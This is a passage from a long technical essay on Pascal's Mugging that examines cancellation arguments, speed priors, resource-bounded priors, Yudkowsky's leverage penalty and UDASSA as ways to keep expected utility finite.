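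In a comment under the post, the philosopher Toby Ord agreed that estimates need adjusting towards a prior, and that a normal or log-normal prior is often a reasonable approximation. He denied that the right prior is log-normal in the mugger's case, but didn't explain why. One possible reason is that a universal prior can't have a thin tail. We know a lot from experience about how much good ordinary actions do, but that experience fits a thin tail and a thick tail almost equally well. Karnofsky's adjustment is a good argument for distrusting rough estimates of a charity's results, but it works against the mugger only for someone who already has a thin-tailed prior.

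### The case for cancellation

So far we have a lower bound on the probability that the stranger is telling the truth. To decide whether to pay, the agent also has to consider worlds in which paying makes things worse.

One such worry is that giving in will attract more muggers. On its own this can't offset the threat, because the agent can only lose as many dollars as it has. A commenter on *Pascal's Mugging* suggested a better version, in which an agent that pays every mugger is less able to respond to a real threat against 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The stakes are then equally large on both sides, and the question is whether they cancel.

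Other commenters thought that the opposing possibilities do cancel. One asked why refusing should make the deaths more likely rather than less. Typing "QWERTYUIOP" might also cause a catastrophe in some outer universe, but nobody avoids typing it, because there is no more reason to expect it to cause a catastrophe than to prevent one. Another said that anyone who takes stakes of 3↑↑↑↑3 seriously should also consider stakes of −3↑↑↑↑3.

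The argument is stronger if the stranger does come from outside our universe. We know nothing about the motives of a being that runs universes and asks for five dollars, and we can infer very little about them from our experience of human honesty. The being might be testing us, or it might punish people who give in to threats. For each story in which paying saves the victims, there is another of about the same complexity in which paying dooms them, and both fit everything we have seen.

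Part of the cancellation argument can be proved. A fixed prefix of d bits can make the machine swap the agent's two options, paying and refusing, from this moment on. So every program that rewards paying has a counterpart that rewards refusing and is at most d bits longer, and vice versa. Let A be the total probability of worlds in which paying saves 3↑↑↑3 people, and B the total probability of worlds in which refusing saves them. Then neither A nor B can be more than about 2^d times the other. If d is 100, this bound still allows one to be about 10^30 times the other.

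Ordinary side effects can be ignored when two choices make them almost equally likely. Whether you leave home now or in a minute may decide whether a hurricane forms years later. If the chance of a hurricane that kills ten thousand people differs by 10^−12 between the two choices, the expected difference is 10^−8 lives, which is small enough to ignore. With 3↑↑↑3 lives at stake, the probabilities under A and B would have to differ by less than one in 3↑↑↑3 for the expected difference to be less than one life. They would have to agree to about as many decimal places as 3↑↑↑3 has digits.

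This is the basis of Yudkowsky's reply. He asks what happens if a machine calculates the two probabilities with no bias toward finding them equal. A difference of 2 to the power of minus a googolplex would be enough to determine its choice. The stranger's words are also evidence, because people do what they say more often than chance would predict. Even the slightest correlation of this kind for beings outside our universe would create a large enough difference.

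He responds to the suggestion that paying might do more expected harm than good: "Let the differential be negative. Same problem." The agent would then keep its money, but only because it had calculated that paying might kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people, and the five dollars would still play no part in the decision.

*Pascal's Muggle* describes a case that involves no stranger, in which a physicist finds simple equations for dark energy which imply that our descendants could create a googolplex people. She wonders whether the effects of her actions on humanity's chance of surviving to do so might cancel exactly, to the googolth decimal place. Her colleague asks how that could happen, since only about a hundred billion people have ever lived, and each person's share of influence over the future could hardly be less than one part in ten trillion. We even know which direction is better in this case, since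 avoiding a war that destroys humanity is better for those future people than starting one.

### A symmetric reference machine

Since the prior depends on the reference machine, we could try to choose one that makes A and B equal. If an agent always has two options, we can build a machine that reads one extra bit before each program. If the bit is 0, the machine runs the program normally. If it is 1, the machine swaps the two options throughout. The machine is still universal, because this lengthens every description by only one bit, and every program now has a mirror image of the same length. Before the agent has any experience, each plan therefore has the same prospects as the plan with the options swapped.

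The symmetry ends as soon as the agent learns something about its actions. The agent's record rules out the mirror of our world, where eating makes people hungrier and walking into walls is harmless. A mirror that fits the record has to keep the past unchanged and swap the options only from now on, so its description again needs the prefix and its d bits.

We could impose a stronger requirement, that the prior stay unchanged when we exchange the options at any single step, whatever has happened before. But then the agent's predictions would be the same after every possible series of actions. It would be certain from the start that its actions make no difference, and no evidence could change that. It would ignore the mugger, but it would also have no reason to eat or to take any other action.

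A compromise would impose the symmetry only where the stakes are enormous and let the agent learn normally about everything else. The weights in such a prior would depend on the payoffs, whereas the weights in a universal prior depend only on program length. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, argues that any prior expresses inductive assumptions that nobody can justify absolutely, and that in this sense no prior is truly universal. On that view, someone may assume that huge stakes balance. But this is an extra assumption about the world, and it doesn't follow from favoring simplicity.

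### The order of summation

Even exact symmetry leaves a difficulty, because there are infinitely many possible stakes. Let a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on be the contributions to expected utility from larger and larger stakes, each at least twice the one before. For each world that adds aₖ to the case for paying, a mirror world subtracts aₖ. If we take each world together with its mirror, the total is

(a₁ − a₁) + (a₂ − a₂) + (a₃ − a₃) + … = 0.

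But we can also group the same terms differently:

a₁ + (a₂ − a₁) + (a₃ − a₂) + (a₄ − a₃) + …

After each bracket the running total is a₁, a₂, a₃, a₄ and so on, so it goes to infinity. Reversing all the signs gives minus infinity. Without any brackets, the running totals of the first series are a₁, 0, a₂, 0, a₃, 0 and so on, which never settle, so the answer of zero comes from the brackets.

There are principled ways to choose an order. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) adds up the contribution of each utility level in turn. This gives the St Petersburg gamble, which pays 2^n with probability 2^−n, a definite infinite value, written log₂ ω. A chance p of playing it is worth p times as much. If paying and refusing have exactly the same probability of every utility, each level contributes the same to both, and it is reasonable to call them equally good. Pairing each world with its mirror is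 also better justified than the shifted grouping, because the two worlds in each pair differ only in which action has which effect.

A defender of cancellation can therefore justify the brackets if the symmetry is exact. But suppose some evidence, such as the stranger's tone of voice, makes every world that rewards paying more probable than its mirror by one part in 10^100. Each bracket then contributes aₖ/10^100 instead of zero. The aₖ grow without limit, so the sum is infinite even with the best choice of brackets. If the evidence favours paying at some levels and refusing at others, the running total can swing between larger and larger positive and negative values.

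### The balance before the mugger arrives

The mugger's argument requires the same precision. In the discussion *Alternate approaches to Pascal's Mugging*, a commenter called Kindly pointed out that a shift of one in a googolplex decides what you should do only if your beliefs were already balanced to within one in a googolplex. If they weren't, some other tiny difference between the actions already determined the choice, and the mugger's words may not change your beliefs enough to reverse it. An agent with a universal prior might turn him away because of a slightly more probable story in which refusing him saves 3↑↑↑3 people.

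The agent also could not easily find out whether A or B is larger, because programs that are still running might add to either. The answer may depend on the reference machine. Switching machines can multiply A and B by different constants, and a factor of two is enough to reverse the sign of a small difference between them.

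## Priors that penalise long computations

The universal prior ignores how long a program runs. In *Pascal’s Mugging*, Yudkowsky asked whether we should also penalize programs for the time and memory they use. The simplest version of this idea gives a program of L bits that runs for t steps a weight of

2^−L / t.

If a prior divides each program's weight by its running time, doubling the running time halves the weight, as adding one bit to the program does. Running for a thousand steps carries the same penalty as about 10 extra bits, and running for a trillion steps the same as about 40. If a world contains 3↑↑↑3 people, and its program needs at least one step for each of them, the time penalty alone divides the program's weight by at least 3↑↑↑3.

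### Kt and the Speed Prior

Levin combined length and time in a measure called Kt:

Kt(x) = the smallest value of |p| + log₂ t, over all programs p that print x in t steps.

Kt comes from a search method that runs all programs side by side and halves a program's share of the time for every extra bit of length. The search finds x after about 2^Kt(x) steps, so Kt(x) is roughly the logarithm of the search time. The description length K(3↑↑↑3) is at most 54 bits on Tromp's machine, but Kt(3↑↑↑3) is at least about as large as a tower of threes two levels shorter than the one that equals 3↑↑↑3, because printing the number's binary digits takes at least log₂(3↑↑↑3) steps.

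Jürgen Schmidhuber, in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000), turned this search into a probability distribution, the Speed Prior. He postulated that the total probability of everything that takes longer than time t to compute should be inversely proportional to t. His version of the search works in phases, and phase i runs every program p of up to i bits for 2^(i−|p|) steps. Each phase takes about twice as long as the one before, so he gives it half the probability. Each program that prints x adds 2^−|p| to the probability of x within that phase, as in the universal prior.

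Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, show that the result is, up to a constant factor, the sum of 2^(−2|p|)/t over all programs that print x. Length counts twice because a longer program has to wait for a later phase and is also less likely to come up within it. They propose a variant, S_Kt, in which length counts once:

S_Kt(x) = the sum of 2^−|p|/t over all programs p that print x in t steps.

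A 54-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps adds 2^−64 to S_Kt but only about 2^−118 to the Speed Prior. Kt depends only on the best program and isn't a probability.

### When expected utility becomes finite

Suppose every program halts, and a world worth N units of value takes at least N steps to run. A program that runs for t steps is then worth at most t, so it adds at most

(2^−L / t) · t = 2^−L

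to expected utility. By Kraft's inequality these terms add up to at most 1, so the total is finite. The mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number, because the probability of his story falls as fast as the stakes rise.

S_Kt also has a far thinner tail. Filan and colleagues prove that it gives a total probability of at most 1/t to everything that takes more than t steps to compute. If each life takes at least one step, the probability that more than 3↑↑↑3 lives are at stake is therefore at most one in 3↑↑↑3, compared with at least 2^−51 under the universal prior.

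Evidence weakens this protection without removing it. Suppose an ordinary world takes T steps to reproduce everything the agent has seen. The mugger's version of that world needs c extra bits, for the mechanism and the number, and N extra steps. Its weight relative to the ordinary world is 2^−c · T/(T + N), and multiplying by N gives less than

T · 2^−c

expected lives. This bound doesn't depend on N, but it does depend on T. If our world has taken 10^120 steps so far, the mugger's story needs about 399 extra bits to bring the expected loss below one life.

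### How narrow the result is

If utility grows as the square of running time, each program adds 2^−L · t instead of 2^−L. The sum is then the average running time under the length-based weights, which is again infinite because, for any k, a very short program can run for 2^k steps and halt. Someone who values relationships between people could have a utility like this, because N people form N(N − 1)/2 pairs.

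The sum is also infinite for any computable utility that grows faster than the running time t, even if it is only t times the number of times you can take the logarithm of t before reaching 1 or less. Dividing the weights by t² instead of t would keep the sum finite for utilities up to t², but a utility of t³ would still make it infinite.

If worlds don't stop by themselves, expected utility can be infinite even when utility grows only linearly with running time. Schmidhuber describes a random procedure that samples from his prior by drawing a time allowance of 2^i steps with probability 2^−i. If a world gains one unit of value at every step until its allowance runs out, every possible allowance adds the same amount to expected utility, and the sum is infinite. Schmidhuber notes that the expected running time of his procedure is infinite for this reason. A utility that grows as the square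 root of running time would have a finite expectation.

The choice of reference machine matters more here than under the universal prior, where changing machines can't make an infinite sum finite. With a penalty on long computations it might, because changing machines also changes running times. Filan and colleagues assume that one universal machine can imitate another with only a polynomial slowdown, so t steps on one could become t² steps on the other. If N lives take N steps on a slow machine and √N steps on a fast one, their value grows linearly with running time on the slow machine but quadratically on the fast one. Expected utility could then be finite on one machine and infinite on the other.

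### Why de Blanc's theorem does not apply

The theorem in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* requires a computable positive lower bound on the probabilities, and a prior that penalises running time has no such bound. A program that halts after t steps has weight at most 1/t, so a lower bound on its weight would limit how long it could run before halting. We could then decide whether any program halts by running it up to its limit, but Turing proved that no method can decide this for all programs.

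A slow hypothesis might still have a high probability if a faster program made the same predictions. But if the hypothesis returns a number the size of a busy beaver number, every program for it has to print that number, and the printing alone takes longer than any computable limit.

Escaping the theorem removes one proof that expected utility diverges. It doesn't show that expected utility converges, and with quadratic utilities it doesn't.

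### Worlds that only display a number

The convergence result assumes that value takes time to compute. But in de Blanc's models, utility depends on what the agent perceives, and a world can display an enormous number without computing anything of that size. Suppose a screen shows "3↑↑↑3" and the utility function counts this as 3↑↑↑3 units of utility. Displaying five characters takes very few steps, so the time penalty is only a few bits.

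| What the program does | Steps | Most it can add to expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulates N lives one at a time | at least N | 2^−L |
| Prints N in binary | at least log₂ N | 2^−L · N / log₂ N |
| Prints a short expression for N | a handful | 2^−L · N, divided by a small number |

Labels of the form "3↑↑↑n" are enough to make the sum infinite. The label needs little more than log₂ n bits and takes about as many steps as n has digits, so its weight falls only slightly faster than 1/n, while its face value is 3↑↑↑n. Writing the numbers out in binary doesn't make the sum finite either, because N/log₂ N grows without limit.

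One remedy is to attach utility to what the program computes instead of what it displays. De Blanc lists utilities that don't depend on perceptions as one way to avoid his theorem's conclusion, and adds that whether expected utility is then finite depends on the utility function. If only simulated lives count, the label the program displays has no value of its own. The label can still be evidence, but a world in which it is true takes at least 3↑↑↑3 steps to compute and a world in which it is false takes very few, so the agent concludes that it is false, which is also how most people want it to respond to the mugger.

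For this to work, the utility function has to find the lives in a computation and ignore any text about them. It also has to treat a life as real only if the program runs it. A short program could print the laws and starting conditions of a world with 3↑↑↑3 people and then stop. If you think the world it describes is real whether or not anyone works out what happens there, its people count, and the penalty is tiny because the program runs only briefly.

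### Lights on a painted backdrop

Yudkowsky called the time penalty "a hack that solves the problem" but asked, "is it true?" He asked whether he should think that the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop because that takes less memory to compute, or that the universe is a rough simulation of his own mind because that takes exponentially less computation than real quantum physics.

We can estimate how strongly a time penalty favors short computations. The usual exact methods of simulating quantum particles on an ordinary computer take a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of particles. Simulating the 10^80 atoms of the observable universe this way would take something like 2^(10^80) steps, a penalty of 10^80 bits. A much cruder program could store a person's lifetime of sensory data and print it. That data is about 2.5 × 10^15 bits, so under S_Kt the program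 has a weight of about 2^−(2.5 × 10^15), which is far larger than the simulation's 2^−(10^80).

So an agent with this prior would never come to believe that an exact quantum simulation produces its experience. In general, n bits of evidence can't favour a hypothesis that takes much more than 2^n steps, because a program that stores the evidence would have a higher weight. Under the Speed Prior the limit is about 2^(2n) steps, since it penalises a program's length twice.

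More evidence can even strengthen belief in the backdrop. Schmidhuber proved for his prior, and Filan and colleagues for theirs, that as the data grow, the probability of programs much slower than the fastest one that fits the data goes to zero. If the full universe needs ever more steps per observation relative to the backdrop, the odds shift steadily towards the backdrop.

The agent's belief that its own world takes few steps to compute also helps protect it from the mugger. The expected number of lives at stake was bounded by T · 2^−c, where T is the number of steps the ordinary world takes. If the agent accepted that its own world had taken 2^(10^80) steps, the mugger's world would carry little extra penalty by comparison, and no story of ordinary length would be complicated enough to offset the stakes.

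### Schmidhuber's defense

Schmidhuber argues that the penalty may well be correct. If someone is computing our universe, perhaps as a by-product of a search for something else, this "Great Programmer" has limited resources and would sensibly use the fastic way of computing everything. An observer knows that the programmer has enough resources to compute at least one copy of her, but she doesn't know how far the computation will go. Schmidhuber thinks she can reasonably assume that the probability of anything is inversely proportional to the resources needed to compute it.

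He accepts that the most likely copies of an observer are essentially those that come from the fastest way of computing her, which comes close to conceding Yudkowsky's point about the rough simulation of a mind. He predicts that the timing of radioactive beta decay, which physicists regard as random, follows a short and fast program, and that the results of measurements on entangled particles do too. He suggests that nobody has found such a pattern because nobody has looked systematically. He also expects the probability that our universe lasts 2^n times longer than it has so far to be at most 2^−n, unless its early states were unusually hard to compute.

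The assumption about resources is the argument's weak point. The mugger's story takes place in an outer world that can run computations of any size, so the observer must assign a probability to such a world. If she is unsure how many steps the programmer can run, and applies the universal prior to that number, the probability that it is more than 3↑↑↑3 is at least 2^−51. The much smaller probability under the penalised prior comes from the further assumption that probability falls as 1/t, where t is the number of steps.

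She would also have to be certain of the time-penalised prior. Suppose she gives it nearly all her confidence but allows one chance in 10^100 that running time doesn't matter. Every program then has a weight of at least 10^−100 times its length-based weight. That restores the computable lower bound, so de Blanc's theorem applies again and an unbounded computable utility has no finite expectation.

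### How well speed priors predict

A defender can also point out that a time penalty makes ordinary prediction only slightly worse. Filan and colleagues consider data from any distribution that a program can estimate to within a constant factor in polynomial time (the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the length of the data). They compare a predictor based on S_Kt with one that uses the true distribution. If each mistake adds at most 1 to the loss, the extra loss over n predictions is at most proportional to √(n log n). If the data follow a rule with no randomness, the total number of errors is at most proportional to log n.

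For example, if a rule's program has a thousand bits and takes n³ steps to print n symbols, the bound over a million symbols is about 1,470 errors for S_Kt, compared with about 1,386 for a predictor that ignores running time. For the Speed Prior, the bound is roughly 2,860, apart from a constant.

The Speed Prior may do worse on random data, since nobody has proved that it does well. It gives a sequence of n fair coin tosses a weight of about 2^−2n instead of 2^−n, so the same proof only shows that the extra loss grows no faster than n, which is true of any predictor. Filan and colleagues suspect that their theorem is false for the Speed Prior. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), restates the result for S_Kt as a form of convergence in which, averaged over time, S_Kt's predictions of the next observation approach the true probabilities.

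Both speed priors are computable, unlike the universal prior. The known methods take exponential time for the Speed Prior and doubly exponential time for S_Kt.

These are good results, but they don't answer Yudkowsky. They are about observations, and a good enough backdrop produces the same observations as real galaxies. An agent that counts lives also cares whether anyone lives in those galaxies, and the two hypotheses differ on that. The bounds are also weak for worlds that take very long to compute. The error bound grows with the logarithm of the running time, so for a world that takes 2^(10^80) steps it is about 10^80 errors, more than anyone could make in a lifetime.

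Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, show another difference between the two kinds of prior. They ask how strongly an agent should expect to find a shorter description of some data after a long search. More computing time can reveal shorter programs, as when digits that look random turn out to be the output of a simple but slow calculation. They measure the search on a busy beaver scale, where level n means running programs for as long as the slowest halting n-bit program takes. Under the length-based prior, the chance of any further improvement roughly halves with each level since the last improvement, so it is small after a long gap but not negligible. Under the Speed Prior, the chance drops to approximately zero immediately.

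They add that this is partly an artifact of using running times on the busy beaver scale, and that the contrast is milder for realistic running times. But the mugger's numbers are on that scale. The Speed Prior gives negligible probability to a hidden pattern that would take 3↑↑↑3 steps to compute, for the same reason that it gives negligible probability to 3↑↑↑3 hidden people.

### Excluding worlds above a fixed limit

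A stricter rule gives probability zero to any world that exceeds some limit on resources. Ozelim and Zenil (2026), in *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, built a small prior of this kind as a standard for testing language models. They enumerated all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions on a very simple machine and allowed each 1,024 steps and 128 memory cells. For some tasks they weighted programs by length alone, and for others by length plus a code for the running time. Because the step limit is so low, the code adds at most 17 bits, so the limit reduces the probability of huge worlds more than the code does.

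If the limit is 10^200 steps and each life takes at least one step, no world is worth more than 10^200 lives. Every expected utility is therefore finite, and the threat against 3↑↑↑3 people has probability zero. A threat against 10^200 people is still possible, and the mugger's story must have about 664 bits of complexity for its low probability to offset the number of lives. A program can also print the label "3↑↑↑3" well within the limit, so an agent that takes that label at face value still pays the mugger, even though its expected utility is finite.

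The limit also has to be a fixed number, because the heavy tail returns if an agent treats the limit as unknown and applies the universal prior to its size.

No evidence can raise a probability of zero. *Pascal's Muggle* describes a physicist whose equations allow for a googolplex future people. An agent that considers only computations of up to 10^200 steps could confirm her equations in every experiment and still be certain that those people will never exist. It would have to believe that the equations stop holding, or that the world ends, before the computation reaches that limit. If the world continued past the limit, the agent would have no hypotheses left, and updating by Bayes' rule would require dividing zero by zero.

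A more flexible rule lets the time limit grow with the amount of data. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) uses a distribution in which a machine runs t random bits as a program for t steps. Earlier methods for predicting with this distribution took time exponential in the data's computational depth, which is roughly how much shorter the data's description would be without the time limit. A newer method gives the machine the earlier data as an extra input and takes only polynomial time for most positions in the data.

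Under such a rule, the agent always has a hypothesis that fits the data it has seen, because a program can store that data. But it treats any pattern that takes too long to compute as noise. Filan and colleagues discuss a predictor that Vladimir Vovk designed in 1989, which requires choosing a polynomial time limit in advance. It runs in polynomial time and learns every distribution simple enough to fit within its limits, but it can't learn some distributions that require slightly more time. S_Kt doesn't require choosing a limit and learns all of these distributions, but it is much slower to compute.

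We can construct a sequence in which a predictor like Vovk's gets every symbol wrong, however long the sequence runs. A program runs the predictor on the data so far, finds which symbol has the higher predicted probability of coming next, and prints the other one. This program is barely longer than the predictor, and it also runs in polynomial time, though with a higher power than the predictor's limit allows. Filan and colleagues use this construction to prove that no program can approximate either speed prior in polynomial time.

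## Priors that penalise influence over many people

A time penalty makes worlds with 3↑↑↑3 people improbable. The economist Robin Hanson suggested doubting instead that the agent would have so much influence in such a world. If 3↑↑↑3 people exist, only a handful of them can decide what happens to all the others, so any one person's chance of being among that handful is about one in 3↑↑↑3. *Pascal's Muggle* calls this a leverage penalty. It lowers a hypothesis's probability in proportion to the number of people whose fate the agent would control, so the penalty grows exactly as fast as the stakes.

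### The counting argument

Yudkowsky allows up to ten people to share responsibility for someone's fate, and allows that fate to be decided up to ten times. Each person then has at most 100 controllers, so a world of M people contains at most 100M pairs of a controller and a controlled person. Someone who controls X people accounts for X of these pairs, so at most 100M/X people can control that many. A randomly chosen person therefore has at most a 100/X chance of controlling X others.

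Sharing out the 100M pairs among M people also shows that the average person controls at most 100 others, however large the world is. Now give each world program of L bits its usual weight of 2^−L, and divide that weight equally among the people in the world. Each program adds at most 100 · 2^−L to the expected number of lives in the agent's hands, and by Kraft's inequality the total is at most 100. In the simplest case, where one person controls all N, the program adds

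2^−L · (1/N) · N = 2^−L.

The penalty makes only the expected effect of the agent's choice finite. Worlds with 3↑↑↑n people in which the agent has no special role keep their full weight, so the expected number of people is still infinite. The agent therefore has to compare its options within each world before adding up the differences across worlds. As with the time penalty, this sum is still infinite if utility grows as N².

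The counting argument fails for infinite populations. Number the people 0, 1, 2 and so on, and let person k decide the fates of everyone from kN + 1 to (k + 1)N. Everyone then controls N people, even though nobody is controlled by more than one person. Yudkowsky responds that if the problem arises only with infinity, infinity itself may be the source of the problem.

A commenter on the essay proposed a case without infinities. A Matrix Lord runs simulated civilizations one after another. In each, he offers someone the chance to pay five dollars to keep a speck of dust out of one person's eye in each of the next googolplex simulations. If one person in a billion gets such an offer, influence over a googolplex of eyes isn't especially rare. But if a simulation holds 10^11 people and receives one speck from each of a googolplex of earlier refusals, the average person in it gets a googolplex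 divided by 10^11 specks. The case breaks the assumption that only a few decisions determine each person's fate, and it threatens convergence only if one person can suffer unlimited harm.

### Why the complexity penalty has to stay

Suppose the agent used only the leverage penalty and gave the mugger's claim a probability of exactly 1/(3↑↑↑3). Paying five dollars would then save one life on average, which is a low price for a life. In *Pascal's Muggle* the agent haggles, offering a penny for 3↑↑↑3/500 lives. It gives this claim a probability of 500/(3↑↑↑3), so the penny would also save one life on average.

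The sum of expected lives doesn't converge either, because claims about N lives, N + 1 lives, N + 2 lives and so on each add one expected life. Their probabilities, 1/N, 1/(N + 1), 1/(N + 2) and so on, also add up to infinity, so one prior can't assign them all to mutually exclusive claims.

Yudkowsky therefore multiplies the two penalties. If describing the number and the mechanism takes 154 bits in total, the agent expects five dollars to save 2^−154 lives, or about 4 × 10^−47. A larger number changes this only because it takes a few more bits to describe.

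Since the two penalties come from unrelated arguments, Yudkowsky asked whether they are consistent, and sketched a universe of universes in which both hold. Every program runs, each gets an amount of reality proportional to 2 to the power of minus its description length, and each world splits its share equally among its parts. He calls this quantity "magical reality fluid" to mark his confusion about it. Commenters objected that nobody could test this picture. He replied that he wanted to show the penalties are consistent, and was not claiming that the picture is true. Hanson commented on the essay that a leverage factor seemed to deal with the basic problem, though he expected people to come up with scenarios that cause problems for it.

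### Evidence for having influence

A low prior can still give way to evidence. Suppose that the galaxies within reach could support 10^80 centuries of life, and that whether they ever do depends on the 10^11 or so people who have lived on Earth. Allowing ten decisions per fate, Yudkowsky puts the prior probability of being one of those people at

10^11 × 10 / 10^80 = 10^−68.

Overcoming this takes about 226 bits of evidence. An ordinary view of a room provides more than that, because plausibly only 10^11 of the 10^80 life-centuries include such a view. This favors being an Earthling by about 10^69 to 1.

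Belonging to a smaller group within humanity adds little to the improbability. If 10^4 people make a major contribution to a project that saves the future, being one of them is less probable by another factor of 10^7, or 23 bits. Simulations of the past would reduce the agent's influence but not eliminate it. If the agent's observations occur in 10^20 simulations for each real occurrence, an Earthling's average share of the future falls from 10^69 life-centuries to 10^49.

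The rule behind these figures is that an agent's experiences must be at least as rare as the influence it claims. No experiences can be that rare when 3↑↑↑3 lives are at stake. Yudkowsky calculates that the evidence a person could take in over a century has a strength of at most 10^(10^26) to 1, assuming a megabit of sensory data a second and at least a one-in-a-trillion chance of error in each bit. Those assumptions actually give about 10^(4 × 10^16) to 1, but either figure is negligible beside 3↑↑↑3.

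The agent still responds in proportion to the evidence, whatever the size of the claim. Suppose the mugger tears open the sky, and one person in a billion hallucinates such a thing. In a world of N people, N/10^9 of them hallucinate it and one sees it for real. The agent's chance of being that one is about 10^9/N, and multiplying by the N lives at stake gives an expected billion lives saved for five dollars. The answer would be the same for 3↑↑↑4 lives, because N cancels.

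But the figure of a billion leaves out the complexity penalty. With both penalties, e bits of evidence, and a story that takes s bits to describe, the expected number of lives saved is about 2^(e − s). Billion-to-one evidence is worth 30 bits, so for a story of 154 bits the expected number is about 5 × 10^−38. To expect to save one life, the agent needs an experience that people hallucinate less than once in 2 × 10^46 lifetimes. The combined prior Yudkowsky recommends therefore gives the mugger's offer a much lower expected value than his dialogue suggests.

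### Rejecting good physics

*Pascal's Muggle* describes a physicist who is in a worse position than the mugger. Her dark-energy equations fit petabytes of telescope data, but they allow for a googolplex future people. Her colleague tells her that the equations must be wrong, because the prior probability of having so much influence is about one in a googolplex. Overcoming that prior would take about 3.3 × 10^100 bits of evidence. Long before he had seen that much, it would be more likely that all the neurons in his brain had rearranged themselves by chance to fake the data than that her equations were right.

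Strictly, the penalty applies to the combined claim that the equations are true, the googolplex people will exist, and the physicist really lives before them. She could keep the equations if she became certain that humanity will die out before those people exist, or that her apparent place in history is an illusion. But she would then be concluding from a measurement of dark energy that humanity is doomed or that her memories are false, and the telescope data support neither conclusion.

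Her actions could still be sensible. The tiny probability and the huge stakes cancel, so she would work to prevent a war that might destroy humanity, with an urgency that depends on the strength of her evidence. Even so, Yudkowsky is nervous about an agent that sees the sky torn open and hands over five dollars while giving odds of 10^9 in 3↑↑↑3 that it is doing any good.

### Changing the prior after seeing the evidence

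Yudkowsky says that if the sky opened, he would conclude that his tiny probability had been a mistake, then hand over the money and listen to the mugger. This is not an update by Bayes' rule, which would only multiply 1/(3↑↑↑3) by the strength of the evidence. The mugger in the dialogue argues that if evidence of at most 10^(10^26) to 1 would persuade you, your probability now should be at least one over that number, and the 3↑↑↑3 lives at stake easily outweigh odds that small.

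Yudkowsky admits that his position is incoherent and blames the limits of a finite mind. Someone might give a theorem X a probability of 50%. After seeing a lemma Y that obviously implies X, they might give X and Y together 90%, although two claims together can't be more probable than either one alone. Their estimate rises because they have learned what their own axioms imply. Similarly, strong evidence for something you thought had a probability of 10^−100 suggests that you estimated the probability badly. But he says that you have to see the evidence, not just imagine it.

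Critics of the penalty reject that last condition, with good reason. You can work out what you would believe if the sky opened before it happens, just as you can come to understand a lemma by thinking about it. Suppose you put the chance of seeing the sky open at 10^−12, and would then give the mugger one chance in a thousand of telling the truth. Your probability now that the mugger is telling the truth can't be below 10^−15, because under Bayes' rule it equals the average of the probabilities you might hold later, weighted by how likely you are to hold each. Conversely, someone who starts at 1/(3↑↑↑3) has at most a 10^15/(3↑↑↑3) chance of ever being justified in reaching 10^−15.

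Yudkowsky also argues that most hypotheses must have tiny probabilities, because otherwise the probabilities would add up to more than 1. This doesn't require a probability as small as 1/(3↑↑↑3) for a claim that fits in a sentence, since the universal prior gives such claims far higher probabilities and still adds up to at most 1. He concedes that the revision rule is "formally a tad underspecified" and calls the whole problem wide open.

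A side bet casts doubt on whether anyone holds a leverage prior. After opening the sky, the mugger adds that if he is telling the truth about the 3↑↑↑3 lives, some unlikely but checkable fact is also true. Most people would then bet a little on that fact at long enough odds. But an agent that still assigns a probability of 10^9 in 3↑↑↑3 to his honesty would learn almost nothing about the fact from his remark. A defender of the leverage prior can accept this, because it is proposed as an ideal prior and doesn't have to describe human beliefs.

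### Refusing as a policy

Another criticism is that people can refuse the mugger without thinking his story so improbable. Anyone known to pay for unsupported stories will hear more of them, so an agent could adopt a rule of ignoring any number that rests only on a stranger's word, and treat 3↑↑↑3 and 3↑↑↑↑3 alike. Once the mugger has torn open the sky, the agent no longer has a reason to follow the rule and pays, because someone with that power doesn't need to lie for five dollars.

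This fits what most people say they would do in both situations. But the cost of attracting liars is limited by the agent's money, as the discussion of cancellation showed, and without a leverage penalty even a small chance of honesty outweighs it. Supporters of the rule reply that the agent's choice is correlated with the choices of everyone who reasons the same way, including people in the worlds at stake. The correlation might even extend to the Matrix Lords' ancestors, who would never have built their machines if they had kept paying in response to one another's bluffs. Paying and refusing would then both have enormous stakes, and the agent again has to know whether they balance.

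Evaluating policies instead of single acts also creates a problem for the penalty itself. Suppose a world contains N copies of you, where N is 3↑↑↑3. A Matrix Lord in disguise approaches one copy and will kill the rest if that copy refuses to pay. Your chance of being that copy is only about 1/N. But if every copy follows the same policy, a policy of paying is certain to save about N lives in that world, so the 1/N no longer offsets the number of lives saved.

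A defender can point to a world that also has N copies, but no Matrix Lord and the usual number of liars. If one copy in 10^10 meets a liar who asks for five dollars, and a life is worth ten million dollars, a policy of paying costs the equivalent of 5 × 10^−17 lives per copy. Refusing is then the better policy if the world with the Matrix Lord is less than 5 × 10^−17 times as probable as the world without one, which requires its description to be about 54 bits longer.

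The critic can answer with a world of N² copies, in which honest Matrix Lords approach N of them and each offer covers N lives, so that N² lives are at stake. The defender replies with a world of N² copies in which all the Matrix Lords are liars, the critic moves to N³, and so on. Each move outweighs all the earlier ones, so the sum does not converge.

The underlying disagreement is about how the number of people in a world should affect its probability. Under the self-indication assumption, a world gets extra weight in proportion to the number of people in it who could be you. If a coin toss creates either one person or two, someone who wakes up afterwards gives the two-person world a probability of 2/3. That probability also gives the right betting odds for anyone who wants to maximize the total winnings of everyone created. In a world with N people, the extra factor of N cancels the leverage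 penalty, leaving 2^−K · N expected lives.

Under a universal prior, these weights add up to infinity, so the self-indication assumption gives no probabilities. The leverage penalty instead requires assigning each world a probability first and then dividing it among the people in that world. But an agent that values every life equally, and knows that its copies choose as it does, has a reason to add up the results across all its copies, which brings the factor of N back as part of the stakes.

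### What it costs to say where you are

The equal division among people has so far been an assumption, but a proposal called UDASSA offers a way to derive it from description length. According to Issa Rice's wiki page *UDASSA*, Wei Dai first proposed it on the everything-list mailing list. In *UD + ASSA*, Finney (2005) described it as the universal distribution, another name for the universal prior, plus an "absolute self selection assumption". Finney's *Summary of UDASSA* explains that you should treat your present moment of experience as a random draw from all such moments, weighted by the universal prior.

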